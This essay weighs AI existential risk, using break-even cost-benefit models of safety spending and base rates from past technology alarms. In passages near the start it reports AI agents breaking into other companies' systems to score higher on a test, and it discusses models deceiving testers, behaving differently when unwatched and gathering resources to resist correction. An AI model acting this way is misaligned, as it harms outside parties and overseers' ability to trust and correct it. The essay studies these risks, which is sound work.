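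Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on the access people give it. Engineers can restrict its permissions, log its actions, require approval for some of them and use other systems to monitor it for unusual behavior. They can do this without being more intelligent than the system, just as a bank can require a second signature on trades made by its most knowledgeable trader. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more intelligence always makes a system much more capable. They think the best humans may already be close to the limit of what is possible in predicting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

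In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system which took instructions so literally would botch ordinary errands, and no company would put it in charge of a factory. They regard accidents and misuse as real problems but think familiar methods of safety engineering can control them.

Recent progress makes this case harder to defend. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) observes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. AI companies also adopt their own systems much faster than hospitals adopt AI, so the slow spread of AI through the economy may offer little protection if the trouble starts inside one of these companies. A sceptic can answer that the companies still depend on chips, electricity and money from outside, all of which people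 control.

### The case for a large risk

The opposing case can be set out as five claims, each of which assumes the ones before it.

1. Companies will build systems that outperform people at most tasks.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that nobody intended, because developers can't write goals into them directly. Training rewards results, and a system learns whatever earns the reward.
3. Tests will fail to reveal this in time, because a capable system can often tell a test from real use and behave well in the test.
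4. The systems will gain enough money, computing power and access to resist correction, since these help with almost any goal.
5. People will permanently lose control or their lives.

The risk grows if AI systems take over AI research, because each generation would help build the next and people would have less time to catch mistakes. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes "a real risk" that progress will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

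An incident in the summer of 2026 gave these claims some support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

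These people have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but their warnings are still testimony. A sceptic can examine the claims one by one. The Hugging Face incident supports the second claim, since nobody had asked the agents to attack other companies. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because OpenAI found out and stopped, and a system that breaks rules to win a test is far less capable than one that could hold off every government.

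People who disagree modestly about each of the five claims can disagree enormously about the overall probability. Someone who gives each claim a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at about 8 per cent. Someone who gives each claim 20 per cent should put it at 0.03 per cent, about 240 times smaller. Neither person need be hysterical or in denial, and accusing them of either would not help them improve any of the five estimates.

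### Evidence that could narrow the gap

An observation can bring the two sides closer to agreement only if they expected different things. Suppose a leading AI company has shelved a model shortly before its planned release because the model did badly in alignment tests. It deceived the testers more often than earlier models had, and it went beyond the tasks they had authorised.

Someone who thinks the risk is small can take this as a sign that safety engineering works. The tests found a fault before the public could use the model, and the company gave up a release in a competitive market, which is evidence against the claim that competition stops companies from holding back. Someone who thinks the risk is large can point out that the company tried to build a well-behaved product and got a deceptive one. On this reading, the tests caught a model that was bad at hiding its faults, and a more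 capable one might pass. Delaying one product is also much easier than stopping development.

Both readings fit the facts, because both sides could have expected some advanced model to fail a test eventually. The failure alone should therefore change neither side's view much. How the company's next models behave could be more informative. If they pass the tests and behave just as well in ordinary use, with outsiders free to check, the third claim in the case for a large risk becomes less likely. It becomes more likely if the models turn out to have deceived people in ways the tests missed.

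A trend across generations of models would be better evidence than results from any single model. Testers could give each new generation the same alignment tests, keep some of them secret, and compare how models act when they seem to believe that nobody is watching. Sceptics should expect misbehaviour to become rarer as engineers learn from their mistakes, while people who fear a catastrophe should expect misbehaviour to persist or become harder to find. But a fall in detected deception could mean either that models deceive less or that they hide it better. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by training some models to deceive and checking whether testers who don't know which ones they are can identify them.

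The speed of progress is easier to observe, and the 2026 panel's answers indicate how much it should matter. An expert might share the panel's median figures for 2100, which are 2 per cent under slow progress and 10 per cent under rapid progress. Ignoring anything in between, her overall estimate is 3.6 per cent if she thinks rapid progress has a one-in-five chance. If she raises that chance to three in five because of METR's results, her estimate nearly doubles to 6.8 per cent, even though she has not changed her mind about how dangerous such systems are.

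Smaller disasters could also change minds, though the direction is disputed. Some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. On that view, an AI accident that killed a few hundred people might lower the risk of catastrophe if governments responded to it. If they did nothing, sceptics would lose one of their better reasons for expecting people to intervene in time.

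## How large a response a disputed risk would justify

People who disagree about how likely a harm is can still work out how likely it would have to be to justify a particular response. Suppose a sprinkler system costs $2,000 and would prevent half the damage if a $400,000 house burned down. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of such a fire is at least 1 per cent. If the house has two owners, and one puts the chance at 2 per cent and the other at 10, both should want the sprinklers without having to settle who is right.

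The chance at which a response costs exactly as much as the loss it is expected to prevent is its break-even probability:

p* = C / (f × L)

Suppose a response has cost C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a harm that would cause a loss L. If the harm has probability p, the response lowers that probability by f × p and so prevents an expected loss of f × p × L. This equals C when p is p* = C / (f × L). People should consider the response worth its cost if their estimate of p is above p*, and excessive if it is below.

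### One risk, three responses

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all 330 million people in the United States, and value each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American government agencies use when they assess safety rules. Agencies derive their figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 in wages to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

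On these assumptions, L is $3.3 quadrillion, about a hundred times what the country produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, but the figure is used only to price small reductions in everybody's risk.

| Cost of the response | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 1% | 0.09% |
| $900 billion | 1% | 2.7% |
| $900 billion | 10% | 0.27% |

The cheapest response costs about $91 per American. At $10 million per life, it breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying by about one in 110,000.

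In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent and the worried group's 20 per cent were both above 0.09 per cent, so either group could support the $30 billion response. So could the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose estimate was 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters should reject a $900 billion response that removes 1 per cent of the risk, but accept one that costs the same and removes 10 per cent. One measure can therefore be proportionate and another excessive on the same estimate of the risk, so a critic who calls the reaction to AI excessive needs to say which measure they mean.

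These comparisons are rough. The forecasts run to 2100, so a response would have to remove its share of the risk until then, and a programme whose effects wore off after five years would remove much less. The sceptics' margin is also so thin that a slightly less effective programme would fail their test.

A response can pass the test without being the best one available. Suppose the $30 billion programme removes 1 per cent of the risk and an expanded version, at $900 billion, removes 2 per cent. For someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent, the expanded version prevents an expected loss of $1.32 trillion, so it passes. But the extra $870 billion prevents only $660 billion of that loss, so the smaller programme is the better choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related result that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 on computer security. Under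 broad assumptions about how spending prevents breaches, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss, and is often far less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to fix.

### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much spending a given level of risk would justify, and takes Covid-19 as a precedent. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think advanced AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per head of about $85,000.

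In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in a single event ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar achieves less than the one before. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Jones then varies these assumptions one at a time.

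| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| The event is twenty years away, not ten | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent of them, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges, so the two-thirds figure is not the probability that such spending is justified. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 would think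 nearly all the runs assumed too high a risk.

The baseline result also fails the break-even test. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The discrepancy comes from the equations in this version of the paper, dated March 2025, which include ten years of spending in the calculation of risk reduction but only one year in the calculation of what people give up.

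Counting the full cost has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. Spending 8.3 per cent of GDP a year would then make sense at a risk of 5 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent. At the baseline risk of 1 per cent, people should spend nothing, because Jones reports that the original equations give zero for a risk of 0.1 per cent. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent. The median AI researcher's estimate in the 2023 survey, 5 per cent, would still justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP a year, while the median superforecaster's estimate would justify no spending.

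That conclusion depends heavily on Jones's pessimism about how much risk spending can remove. In the baseline, the first $30 billion removes only about a thirtieth of 1 per cent of the risk. The $30 billion response in the earlier illustration removes 1 per cent and so breaks even at a far lower probability, but neither risk reduction was measured.

### Catastrophes in general

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assess a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance that one of these three causes such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85 per cent. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least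 0.1 percentage points.

Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, reducing the risk by that amount would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7 per cent a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government counts only the benefits to Americans who are already alive, about $517 billion.

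This method needs only an estimate of the chance that the package prevents a catastrophe. That chance is the risk multiplied by the effectiveness of the response, so the two don't have to be estimated separately. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the package breaks even if the chance is about one in 1,600. They defend their estimate of one in 1,000 by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in every thousand. Many readers may agree, but the argument includes no data that would persuade someone who doubts the measures would work.

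The package also has little bearing on whether to spend vast sums on AI, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. By their method, that part would pay for itself if it had about a one-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone could accept this and still reject Jones's trillions, since the first few billion dollars might fund the most useful research and leave little for the next trillion to achieve.

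### What funders spend now

Actual spending is much closer to Shulman and Thornley's figure than to Jones's. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Other philanthropic funders probably bring the 2026 total to somewhat under $2 billion.

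Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That recommendation comes from the same modelling, so it holds only if the risk is higher than 1 per cent or the spending is more effective than the baseline assumes.

AI companies also pay for safety research, but they don't publish figures that outsiders can easily compare. Olson (2026) roughly estimated their staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Anthropic alone spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training, according to Epoch AI's figures.

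Critics of AI safety regard the same philanthropy as a sign of excess. By Nirit Weiss-Blatt's count, reported in Fortune (2025), a few donors have spent more than $1 billion in total on existential risk from AI. Whether that is a lot depends on what the spending achieved. If the grants lead a legislature to pass a law that costs the economy $100 billion, C in the break-even formula has to include that $100 billion, and the grants add little to it. If the law is worth having despite its cost, the grants achieved a lot for little money.

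Low spending doesn't prove that more would help. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is a shortage of its own staff. Three hundred times as much money next year wouldn't produce three hundred times as many good researchers. More money may be coming anyway. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Much of the money for scrutinising AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices.

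### Disputes about what a response would achieve

In the break-even formula, the share of the risk that a response removes (f) matters as much as the risk itself, and people know just as little about it. A $900 billion response that removes 10 per cent of the risk breaks even if the probability of catastrophe (p*) is 0.27 per cent. If it removes only 0.1 per cent, p* rises to 27 per cent. If it removes 0.01 per cent, p* is about 270 per cent, so the response would not be worth the money even if catastrophe were certain.

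*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who moves computing power from an AI company's customers to its safety research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, the move lowers it to 51 per cent. If the chance is 25 per cent, the move lowers it to 14 per cent. The move therefore removes about a third of the risk in the first case and over two-fifths in the second, which would justify it even if it were very expensive. But these results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge and how much that knowledge lowers the danger, and a sceptic about safety research would start with different ones.

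The effect of a response also depends on what rivals do. If one company stops and its competitors carry on, it may be the only one to lose out and still remove almost none of the risk. Jones described this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Each reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down, and that it may be more careful than the others, so it keeps going.

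Greater danger doesn't necessarily make competing companies more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would ruin the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when each compares leading with following. In this model, the worse the possible catastrophe, the wider the range of cases in which a competitor deploys its system before the expected gains justify the risk. This suggests that warnings alone may achieve little. An agreement that bound all the leading companies would remove more of the risk than one company's pause, but it would be much harder to get. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

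A response can even increase the danger, making f negative. No probability of catastrophe would then justify it, and the larger the threat, the more harm the response would do. Jones mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth could sometimes be safer, because a society would spend less time advanced enough to be in danger but not yet rich enough to spend properly on protection. If this holds for AI, slowing down could prolong the dangerous period. Someone who thinks safety research needs time would instead expect slowing down to reduce the danger.

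People can also respond badly to a danger that everyone agrees is real. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the extra traffic killed about 1,500 people in the following year. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) argues that large AI firms are using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. A licensing law written for that purpose would be a poor response even if the warnings were true, because it might leave a few companies with more power and no better control over their systems.

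### The price of delay

Slowing AI down could lead to deaths as well as cost money. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people of cures for diseases, so C should include that loss.

About three million Americans die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would lead to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, and that a one-year pause would delay the treatments by a year. The pause would then result in 300,000 more deaths. A pause that removed 10 per cent of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if that risk were about 0.9 per cent. If the pause removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the risk would have to be about 9 per cent. These figures don't depend on the monetary value assigned to a life, because the harm and the benefit are both measured in lives.

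The example counts every death equally, but many of the people saved by new treatments would be old, while a catastrophe would also kill children. It also assumes that the treatments would reach patients as soon as the technology allowed. If hospitals took another decade to adopt them for unrelated reasons, a year's pause in developing AI might delay the treatments by much less than a year.

In an earlier paper (2024), Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his conclusion that explosive growth outweighs the risk of extinction only if people have "near-log utility" or expect to live much longer. With log utility, each doubling of income makes a person better off by the same amount, however rich she already is. If each doubling instead adds less than the one before, a rich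 person has little reason to risk her life to become richer. Longer lives change the calculation because the gain, like the possible loss, is in years of life.

How much people lose by waiting also depends on what would happen without advanced AI. A summary for non-economists of Jones's 2024 paper, *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to include economic growth from other sources and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If medicine and incomes would keep improving anyway, people would lose less from a pause than if both were stagnant.

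### When the size of the loss decides everything

The calculations so far have mostly counted people alive now. Some philosophers argue that extinction would be far worse because it would also prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Suppose this makes L a million times larger. The $30 billion response then breaks even at a probability of about one in a billion, and the $900 billion response that removes 1 per cent of the risk breaks even at about one in 37 million. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million would have to support both.

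Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but however unlikely the mugger is to keep his promise, he can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. If people accept this reasoning about AI, almost no response could count as excessive. They would also have to pay for protection against every other imaginable threat to humanity, including the remote chance that the protection causes a disaster.

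Shulman and Thornley make a similar complaint about one argument for longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. They say the argument goes too far because it would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept. They want governments to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. This limits how large a response a risk can justify, but leaving future people out of the analysis is a moral choice, and many people think human extinction would be a terrible loss in itself.

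Pascal's mugging is a much weaker objection when the probability isn't tiny. Householders routinely insure against fire, though the chance of one in a given year is well under 1 per cent, and nobody thinks they are wrong to do so. The illustration with three responses counts only Americans alive today, and its cheapest response would be justified even at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent. The objection does apply to anyone who concedes that a catastrophe is almost impossible but still demands a costly response because so many future lives are at stake.

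A high risk can also reduce what there is to lose. Growiec and Prettner find in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that people become more impatient when they face a greater risk of extinction, and so have less incentive to invest in avoiding it. If humanity will probably die out soon from some other cause, preventing an AI catastrophe saves fewer years of life. L would then be smaller for someone who fears several causes of extinction than for someone who fears only AI.

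### How far the method avoids the circle

The break-even method lets people judge some responses without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A critic who accepts the other figures but calls the $30 billion programme excessive has to put the risk below 0.09 per cent. He can defend that estimate with evidence about AI, but not by calling the programme's supporters panicked. A supporter has to show only that the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.09 per cent, not that catastrophe is likely.

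The method works best when everyone's estimate falls on the same side of the break-even point. For a more expensive response, such as one that breaks even at 2.7 per cent, the sceptics' estimate is too low and the worried group's is high enough, so the decision still depends on their disagreement about the risk. They may also disagree about whether the response would work, what people would lose by waiting, and whether future generations count. But they can see which of these disagreements affects the decision. If the worried group conceded that a pause by one company would accomplish nothing, both groups could reject the pause without changing their estimates of the danger.

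None of this shows how frightened anyone should be. A woman who lies awake convinced that AI will kill her children may overestimate the risk. But if she asks only for the $30 billion programme, the sceptics' own estimate is high enough to justify it.

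## What past alarms can and cannot show

A critic of AI concern who has no estimate of the danger can still ask what became of earlier alarms. The argument goes like this:

1. Most past alarms about new technologies turned out to be wrong.
2. Concern about AI resembles those alarms.
3. So concern about AI is probably wrong too.

This argument isn't circular, because a historian could establish both premises without having any opinion about AI. An insurer reasons the same way when pricing a policy for a driver she has never met. She looks at a reference class, meaning a set of similar past drivers, and finds the base rate, which here is the share of them who crashed. If 95 of 100 similar alarms had come to nothing, someone who knew nothing else about AI could sensibly start by giving this one a 5 per cent chance of being right.

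### From radio to chatbots

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. She compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) describes Preston's study and finds very similar fears about novels, comic books, television, video games and social media.

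In Orben's account, the cycle has four stages. People become worried about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the cause, which wins them headlines, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because no theory carries over from the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

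Several writers apply this history to AI. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) called the alarm about systems like ChatGPT a familiar "tech panic" and advised lawmakers to hold off until the hysteria passed. The economist Jeffrey Miron argues that catastrophic predictions about new technologies consistently overestimate harm and underestimate how well people adapt. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, he writes that this time might be different, but that he would bet against it.

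*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) draws on predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller also complains that people who give AI a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity within a decade can't be proved wrong, because if humanity survives they will claim to have been 90 per cent right.

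Morgenthau left no room for doubt, so he was wrong. But Mueller's complaint about 10 per cent forecasts also limits what a list of failed warnings can prove. If each of ten past dangers had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of escaping all ten would be 35 per cent. A list of ten disasters that never happened therefore wouldn't show that the people who feared them had overestimated the risk.

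Orben's history gives the first premise less support than it seems to. In Orben's account, people stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, not because research settled the matter, and a fear can fade this way even if it was correct. The defender can fairly answer that if radio had seriously harmed half of America's children, somebody would have noticed. That rules out large harms but not subtle ones. Orben herself writes that the past is often too different from the future to predict what new technologies will do, and that harmful ones are "just a matter of time".

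### Examples on both sides

People who use this argument often give just one or two examples, and coffee is a favourite. In December 1675 Charles II ordered the closure of England's coffee houses, where he thought disaffected people were spreading lies about his government, but he backed down within days. People who cite this episode argue that coffee proved harmless, so AI will too.

One false alarm proves almost nothing, because everybody already knew that some alarms are false. Other alarms were right, including doctors' warnings about cigarettes and chemists' warning in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. A critic who goes looking for a false alarm and finds one shows only that there was at least one to find. An alarm drawn at random would be better evidence, though still only one case.

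Some of the alarms most often cited as mistaken were not clearly wrong. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 sets out the argument from false alarms before disputing it, and includes warnings that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before a crowd stormed the Bastille. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers around 1820 and only a few thousand by the 1860s. The weavers had correctly predicted their own fate, although their descendants were much richer. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* argues that new technologies have often done net harm in the short term and good only later, with some advances in medicine and public health as the main exception.

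Miron's list has a different problem. It includes people who underestimated a technology rather than exaggerating a danger. Ken Olsen, the founder of a computer company, said in 1977 that nobody had a reason to keep a computer at home, and the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. People worried about AI accuse the sceptics of the same mistake.

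People worried about AI also argue from single cases. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story to people who think superintelligence is impossible. It's a good reason not to be completely certain of that, but experts have also correctly called perpetual motion machines impossible.

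### How much a resemblance should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the argument needs. Let S be the claim that a threat is serious, and F the observation that the alarm about it looks like a panic: it is sudden, angry and full of exaggerated stories. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds of S after observing F = odds of S before × P(F | S) / P(F | not S)

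P(F | S) is the share of serious threats whose alarms look like panics, and P(F | not S) is the same share for threats that aren't serious. Only the ratio between them determines how much a panic-like alarm should change the odds that a threat is serious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threat has a 10 per cent chance of being serious, or odds of 1 to 9, and that 90 per cent of false alarms look like panics. If 70 per cent of warranted alarms also look like panics, learning that this alarm looks like one multiplies the odds by 70/90, and the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. If just 20 per cent of warranted alarms look like panics, the chance falls to about 2.4 per cent.

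In the same calculation with 1,000 alarms, 100 are warranted and 900 are false. Of the false alarms, 810 look like panics. If 70 of the warranted ones also look like panics, then 70 of the 880 alarms that look like panics are warranted, or about 8 per cent.

| Share of warranted alarms that look like panics | Chance that a panic-like alarm is warranted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 8.0% |
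| 90% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

So the argument depends on how often warranted alarms look like panics. If they do so more often than false alarms, the resemblance is a reason for slightly more worry. And if the starting figure of 10 per cent already came from a record of panic-like alarms, a critic who lowers it because AI concern looks like a panic is counting the same evidence twice.

Even the largest fall in the table might not change what anyone should do. If the threat were an AI catastrophe, 2.4 per cent would still be far above the 0.09 per cent at which the $30 billion programme in the earlier illustration breaks even.

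### Real dangers that looked like panics

Some warranted alarms have looked just like panic. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agents and bomb experts converged on a family's mailbox in Tyler, Texas, to deal with a device made of batteries and green duct tape, which turned out to be a flashlight an eight-year-old had made for school. An airport near Baltimore closed a concourse because of powdered coffee creamer. Reason's March 2002 article *Panic Attacks* collects these incidents. They could appear in a history of imaginary threats, even though terrorists had just killed nearly 3,000 people.

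AIDS is a similar case. In September 1985, parents in Queens, New York, kept thousands of children out of school because the city had allowed one pupil with the disease to attend. The parents were wrong about how AIDS spreads, but it has since killed more than 40 million people. People can be badly mistaken about the details of a danger without exaggerating its size.

Other serious dangers caused hardly any public outcry. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. Such a case lowers the share of warranted alarms that look like panics only if an inspector's report counts as an alarm. If only a public outcry counts, nearly every alarm in the sample, warranted or not, will look rather like a panic, and we will learn very little from the resemblance about which alarms are warranted.

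### Lists that leave out the true alarms

The literature on moral panics can't be used to estimate what share of past alarms were excessive. Disproportionality is part of the definition of a moral panic, so scholars list an alarm as one after judging it excessive, and remove it if they change their minds, as Philip Jenkins did about child pornography. A list compiled this way would consist almost entirely of excessive alarms even if most alarms were justified.

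Other books cover the alarms that were warranted. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*, mostly about dangers that governments were warned of and ignored. Someone who read only those volumes would conclude that people who raise alarms are almost always right.

Lists of supposed false alarms can include real risks. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second of those volumes, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 alleged government overreactions to health or environmental risks against the current science. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, including acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Only four cases met their definition of a false alarm: an American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976,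 warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and extra planting of maize against a blight that didn't return.

That definition was strict, requiring both that regulators had acted and that scientists were highly confident the risk did not exist. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism didn't count, even though large studies found no link, because no government restricted the vaccine. It would count for anyone asking whether the public was wrong to be afraid. So four in 88 is not the rate at which alarms turn out to be false. The sample couldn't provide that rate anyway, because it consisted entirely of alarms that somebody had already called false. The result does show that a writer who lists overreactions without checking each one will probably include some real dangers.

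Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, treats 1940s newspaper warnings about the first electronic computers as one more overblown panic. Newspapers described the computers as "the controlled monster" and warned that it could soon become "the monster in control". They were wrong about the timing, since machines haven't taken control in the decades since. But people now give a similar warning about AI, and whether machines could ever take control is still in dispute, so a historian would have to leave that part of the 1940s warning undecided.

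### Disasters that people prevented

A warning is usually a prediction of what will happen if nobody acts. When people do act and the predicted harm does not occur, the warning looks foolish, whether or not it was right.

The best-known example is the Y2K bug. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would have read the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Planes kept flying and the power stayed on, and many people concluded that it had been a false alarm.

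The bug was real, and some of the faults that still occurred were serious. For several hours, the Pentagon could not process information from some of its spy satellites. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and staff wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Without any repairs, there would have been many more such failures.

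Still, some of the money was probably wasted. Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States and had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that organisations could have fixed many less important systems only if they failed. Defenders of the effort reply that countries which started late benefited from software that others had already repaired. Both could be right, because Y2K involved two alarms. Engineers correctly warned that unrepaired programs would fail, but the fear that civilisation would collapse at midnight was exaggerated, at least by late 1999, when most of the important repairs were finished. A historian could therefore count Y2K as a true alarm, a false alarm or one of each.

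Sometimes we can rule out prevention as the reason a feared disaster didn't happen. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire American population. Hansen and Tickner report that only about 40 million people out of 200 million were vaccinated, and that the epidemic never came. Since the unvaccinated were spared too, the vaccine can't have prevented it. The alarm was false, but officials had good reasons for it, because no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. So even a clear false alarm doesn't show that people were foolish to act on what they knew.

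The same doubt applies to Mueller's nuclear examples. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial saying that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. But fear is one of the things that makes people decide. If fear helped bring about the test bans and arms treaties, the warnings were part of the reason they didn't come true. Mueller thinks the international system was quite stable anyway, but we can't test whether it would have stayed stable without that fear.

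### Why nobody records an extinction

Any alarm about human extinction that people can look back on was false, because otherwise nobody would be left to look back. Our survival is still some evidence about how large those risks were, although some writers infer that it is none. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen, hears them all fire, and finds himself alive. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

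Our survival is still good evidence that past dangers didn't carry enormous risks, though it is poor evidence against moderate ones. If ten past dangers had each carried a 50 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in 1,000, so it's reasonable to conclude that they didn't. At 10 per cent each, the chance would have been 35 per cent, as in the earlier example.

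Forecasting websites have a related problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats a warning that forecasters on Metaculus, who earn points for accurate predictions, can safely predict that humanity will survive, because their scores won't matter if it doesn't.

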